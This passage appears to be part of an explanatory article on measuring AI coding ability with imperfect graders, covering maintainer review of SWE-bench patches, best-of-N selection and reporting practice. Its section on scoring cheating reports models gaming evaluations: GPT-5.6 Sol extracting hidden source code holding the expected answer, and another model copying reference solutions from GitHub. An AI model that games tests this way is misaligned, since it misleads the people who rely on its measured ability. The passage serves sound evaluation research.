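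Scores from the two versions aren't comparable. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) compared 71 tasks that appear in both and found that the tests had changed in 28 and only the wording had changed in another 37. Changes in what agents can access may matter even more. Dan and colleagues cite a separate repair project in which blocking leaked solutions turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes.

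### Passing tests and satisfying a maintainer

Even sound tests leave a specification gap if the score is meant to measure how useful a model's work would be. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each patch, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

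The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68%. To allow for this strictness, METR divided every approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%. This is the correction above with a false-positive rate of zero and a false-negative rate of 32%. It assumes that the maintainers are as likely to reject a good patch from a model as one from a person.

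After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 points below the automated scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests weren't good enough to accept. Some failed to fix the problem or broke other code, which makes them false positives by most definitions. Others were only badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions, and these count as errors only if the score is meant to cover code quality.

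In the main analysis, METR assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. A check of 31 such patches, covering 27 problems, found one problem where the tests had rejected valid work. METR used this small sample to estimate a single false-negative rate for all five models, because it had too little data to estimate one for each. Adjusting for that rate barely changed the result, but differences between models could have gone unnoticed.

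The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review, so the gap doesn't measure a fixed limit on what models can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may write code that maintainers like better. The automated scores rose faster than the maintainers' scores, by 9.6 points a year, but this difference was only weakly significant and mostly disappeared when the analysis included only models that were the best at their release.

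### How to score cheating

When a model cheats, how the evaluator counts the attempt can matter more than anything else in the evaluation. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

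| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure could underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success measures how well the model can satisfy the grader, whether or not it cheats. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model at this level.

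As The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* points out, the choice also determines whether GPT-5.6 Sol ranks below or far above Claude Mythos Preview, which had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long, so the higher estimates would be unreliable even without cheating.

A better approach, if the evaluator has the resources, is to block the cheating and run the tasks again. Before they closed off the internet, Dan and colleagues found that one model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them. Counting the copied solutions as failures or successes without a rerun would have given the model credit for none or all of the 351 tasks, respectively.

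### Choosing the best of many outputs

Developers can also use a grader to improve a model's answers without training, by sampling many outputs and submitting one that the grader accepts. Taking more samples makes it more likely that at least one passes, but not that an accepted output is correct.

Let *c* be the share of samples that are correct on a given problem and *q* = α + Jc the share that the grader accepts. If the developer draws *N* independent samples and submits a random accepted one, the chance that it is correct is

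$$\text{accuracy} = \text{precision} \times \left(1-(1-q)^N\right)$$

The second factor is the chance that at least one sample passes. It approaches 1 as *N* grows, so accuracy approaches precision but can't exceed it. The table applies this to a problem where 5% of samples are correct, with a perfect verifier and with each of the two test suites from the section on filtering.

| Samples | Perfect verifier | 0.5% false positives | 5% false positives |
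|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 39% | 32% |
| 50 | 92% | 85% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 91% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 91% | 51% |

When the grader used to select outputs has a 5% false positive rate, going from 50 samples per problem to 1,000 barely improves the accuracy of the selected outputs. If the developer also uses that grader to report the result, the measured score rises from 10% with one sample to 99% with 50, because nearly every problem has at least one output that passes. The developer therefore needs to use a different grader to report the score.

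The limit applies to real test suites too. In the SWE-Gym audit described earlier, Zhang and colleagues grouped tasks by how often the model passed them. The share of distinct passing fixes that were wrong ranged from 19% to 36% across the groups. A developer who picked one of those fixes at random would therefore submit a wrong one roughly a fifth of the time or more, even on the easiest tasks.

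When a grader's scores are used to pick one output from a set of samples, accuracy can fall rather than level off as the set grows, because choosing the highest score favors the outputs the grader overrates most. Suppose one wrong output in 1,000 contains text that a judge gives the maximum score, and correct outputs always score slightly lower. If 95% of samples are wrong, a set of 10 has about a 1% chance of containing such an output, a set of 1,000 has a 61% chance, and a set of 5,000 has a 99% chance. As the set grows, accuracy rises at first and then falls almost to zero. An audit of 200 wrong outputs would miss the problem 82% of the time.

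Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that fits this example. With many samples, the best achievable accuracy depends on how many correct outputs the grader accepts when its threshold is so strict that it accepts almost no wrong ones. Developers can't predict this accuracy from tests with few samples, so a developer who plans to choose among 1,000 outputs has to test the selection at that scale.

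### What to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol so that readers can compare results from different studies. Five items matter most for a published score.

1. The grader's version and settings, including how it extracts answers, what the model could access and how long it could run. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, for example, states that the tests run without internet access and with later project history removed, and it keeps a dated log of changes.
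2. Both error rates, with intervals, measured on outputs from the models that the score covers. For a judge, the developer should also report how often it accepts outputs designed to fool it.
3. The grader used for evaluation, named separately from any grader used for training or selection. Gupta and Joshi note that the same training method has received different scores in papers that used different evaluation graders.
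4. Results for more than one model family. When Dan and colleagues ran three models with three kinds of agent software, the choice of software moved GLM-5.3's score by 0.9 points and Inkling's by 7.5. Testing only GLM-5.3 would have suggested that the choice hardly mattered.
5. Human review of a sample of accepted and rejected outputs, including the steps the model took. The developers in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) removed leaked solutions from their benchmarks, had a judge look for cheating in all their evaluation runs, and then reviewed the runs manually. They found no significant cheating.

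Publishing the individual verdicts and the grading code lets other people find errors that the developer missed and rescore the outputs.

A public leaderboard should use a programmatic checker wherever the task allows one, because everyone can run the same version and a judge model may favor some models' style. The checker should run in a fresh container, and the organizers should rescore every entry whenever they change the checker. They also have to keep auditing it, since stronger models expose faults that weaker ones did not. If the task needs a judge model, the organizers can fix its version and prompt and have people check a sample of each entrant's graded outputs.

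A partial checker or an audited judge is often enough for an internal comparison between two versions of a model. If the two versions make similar mistakes, as they may, the grader's errors affect both scores about equally, and the comparison can show which version is better even if neither score is accurate. This stops working if one version was trained against that grader or a similar one, so the developer should use a different grader and read outputs from tasks where the two versions received different verdicts.

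A release decision shouldn't depend on one automated score. The developer needs the most exact checks available, a separate grader, and experts who read the model's work. Which grading errors matter most depends on what the developer is trying to show. False positives are the greater danger when showing that a model is good enough for customers. False negatives are worse when showing that it lacks a dangerous ability, because they make the model look less capable than it is. In that case, the developer should also report the score with cheating counted as success, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR concluded that the model wasn't far beyond its competitors based on other benchmark results, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.
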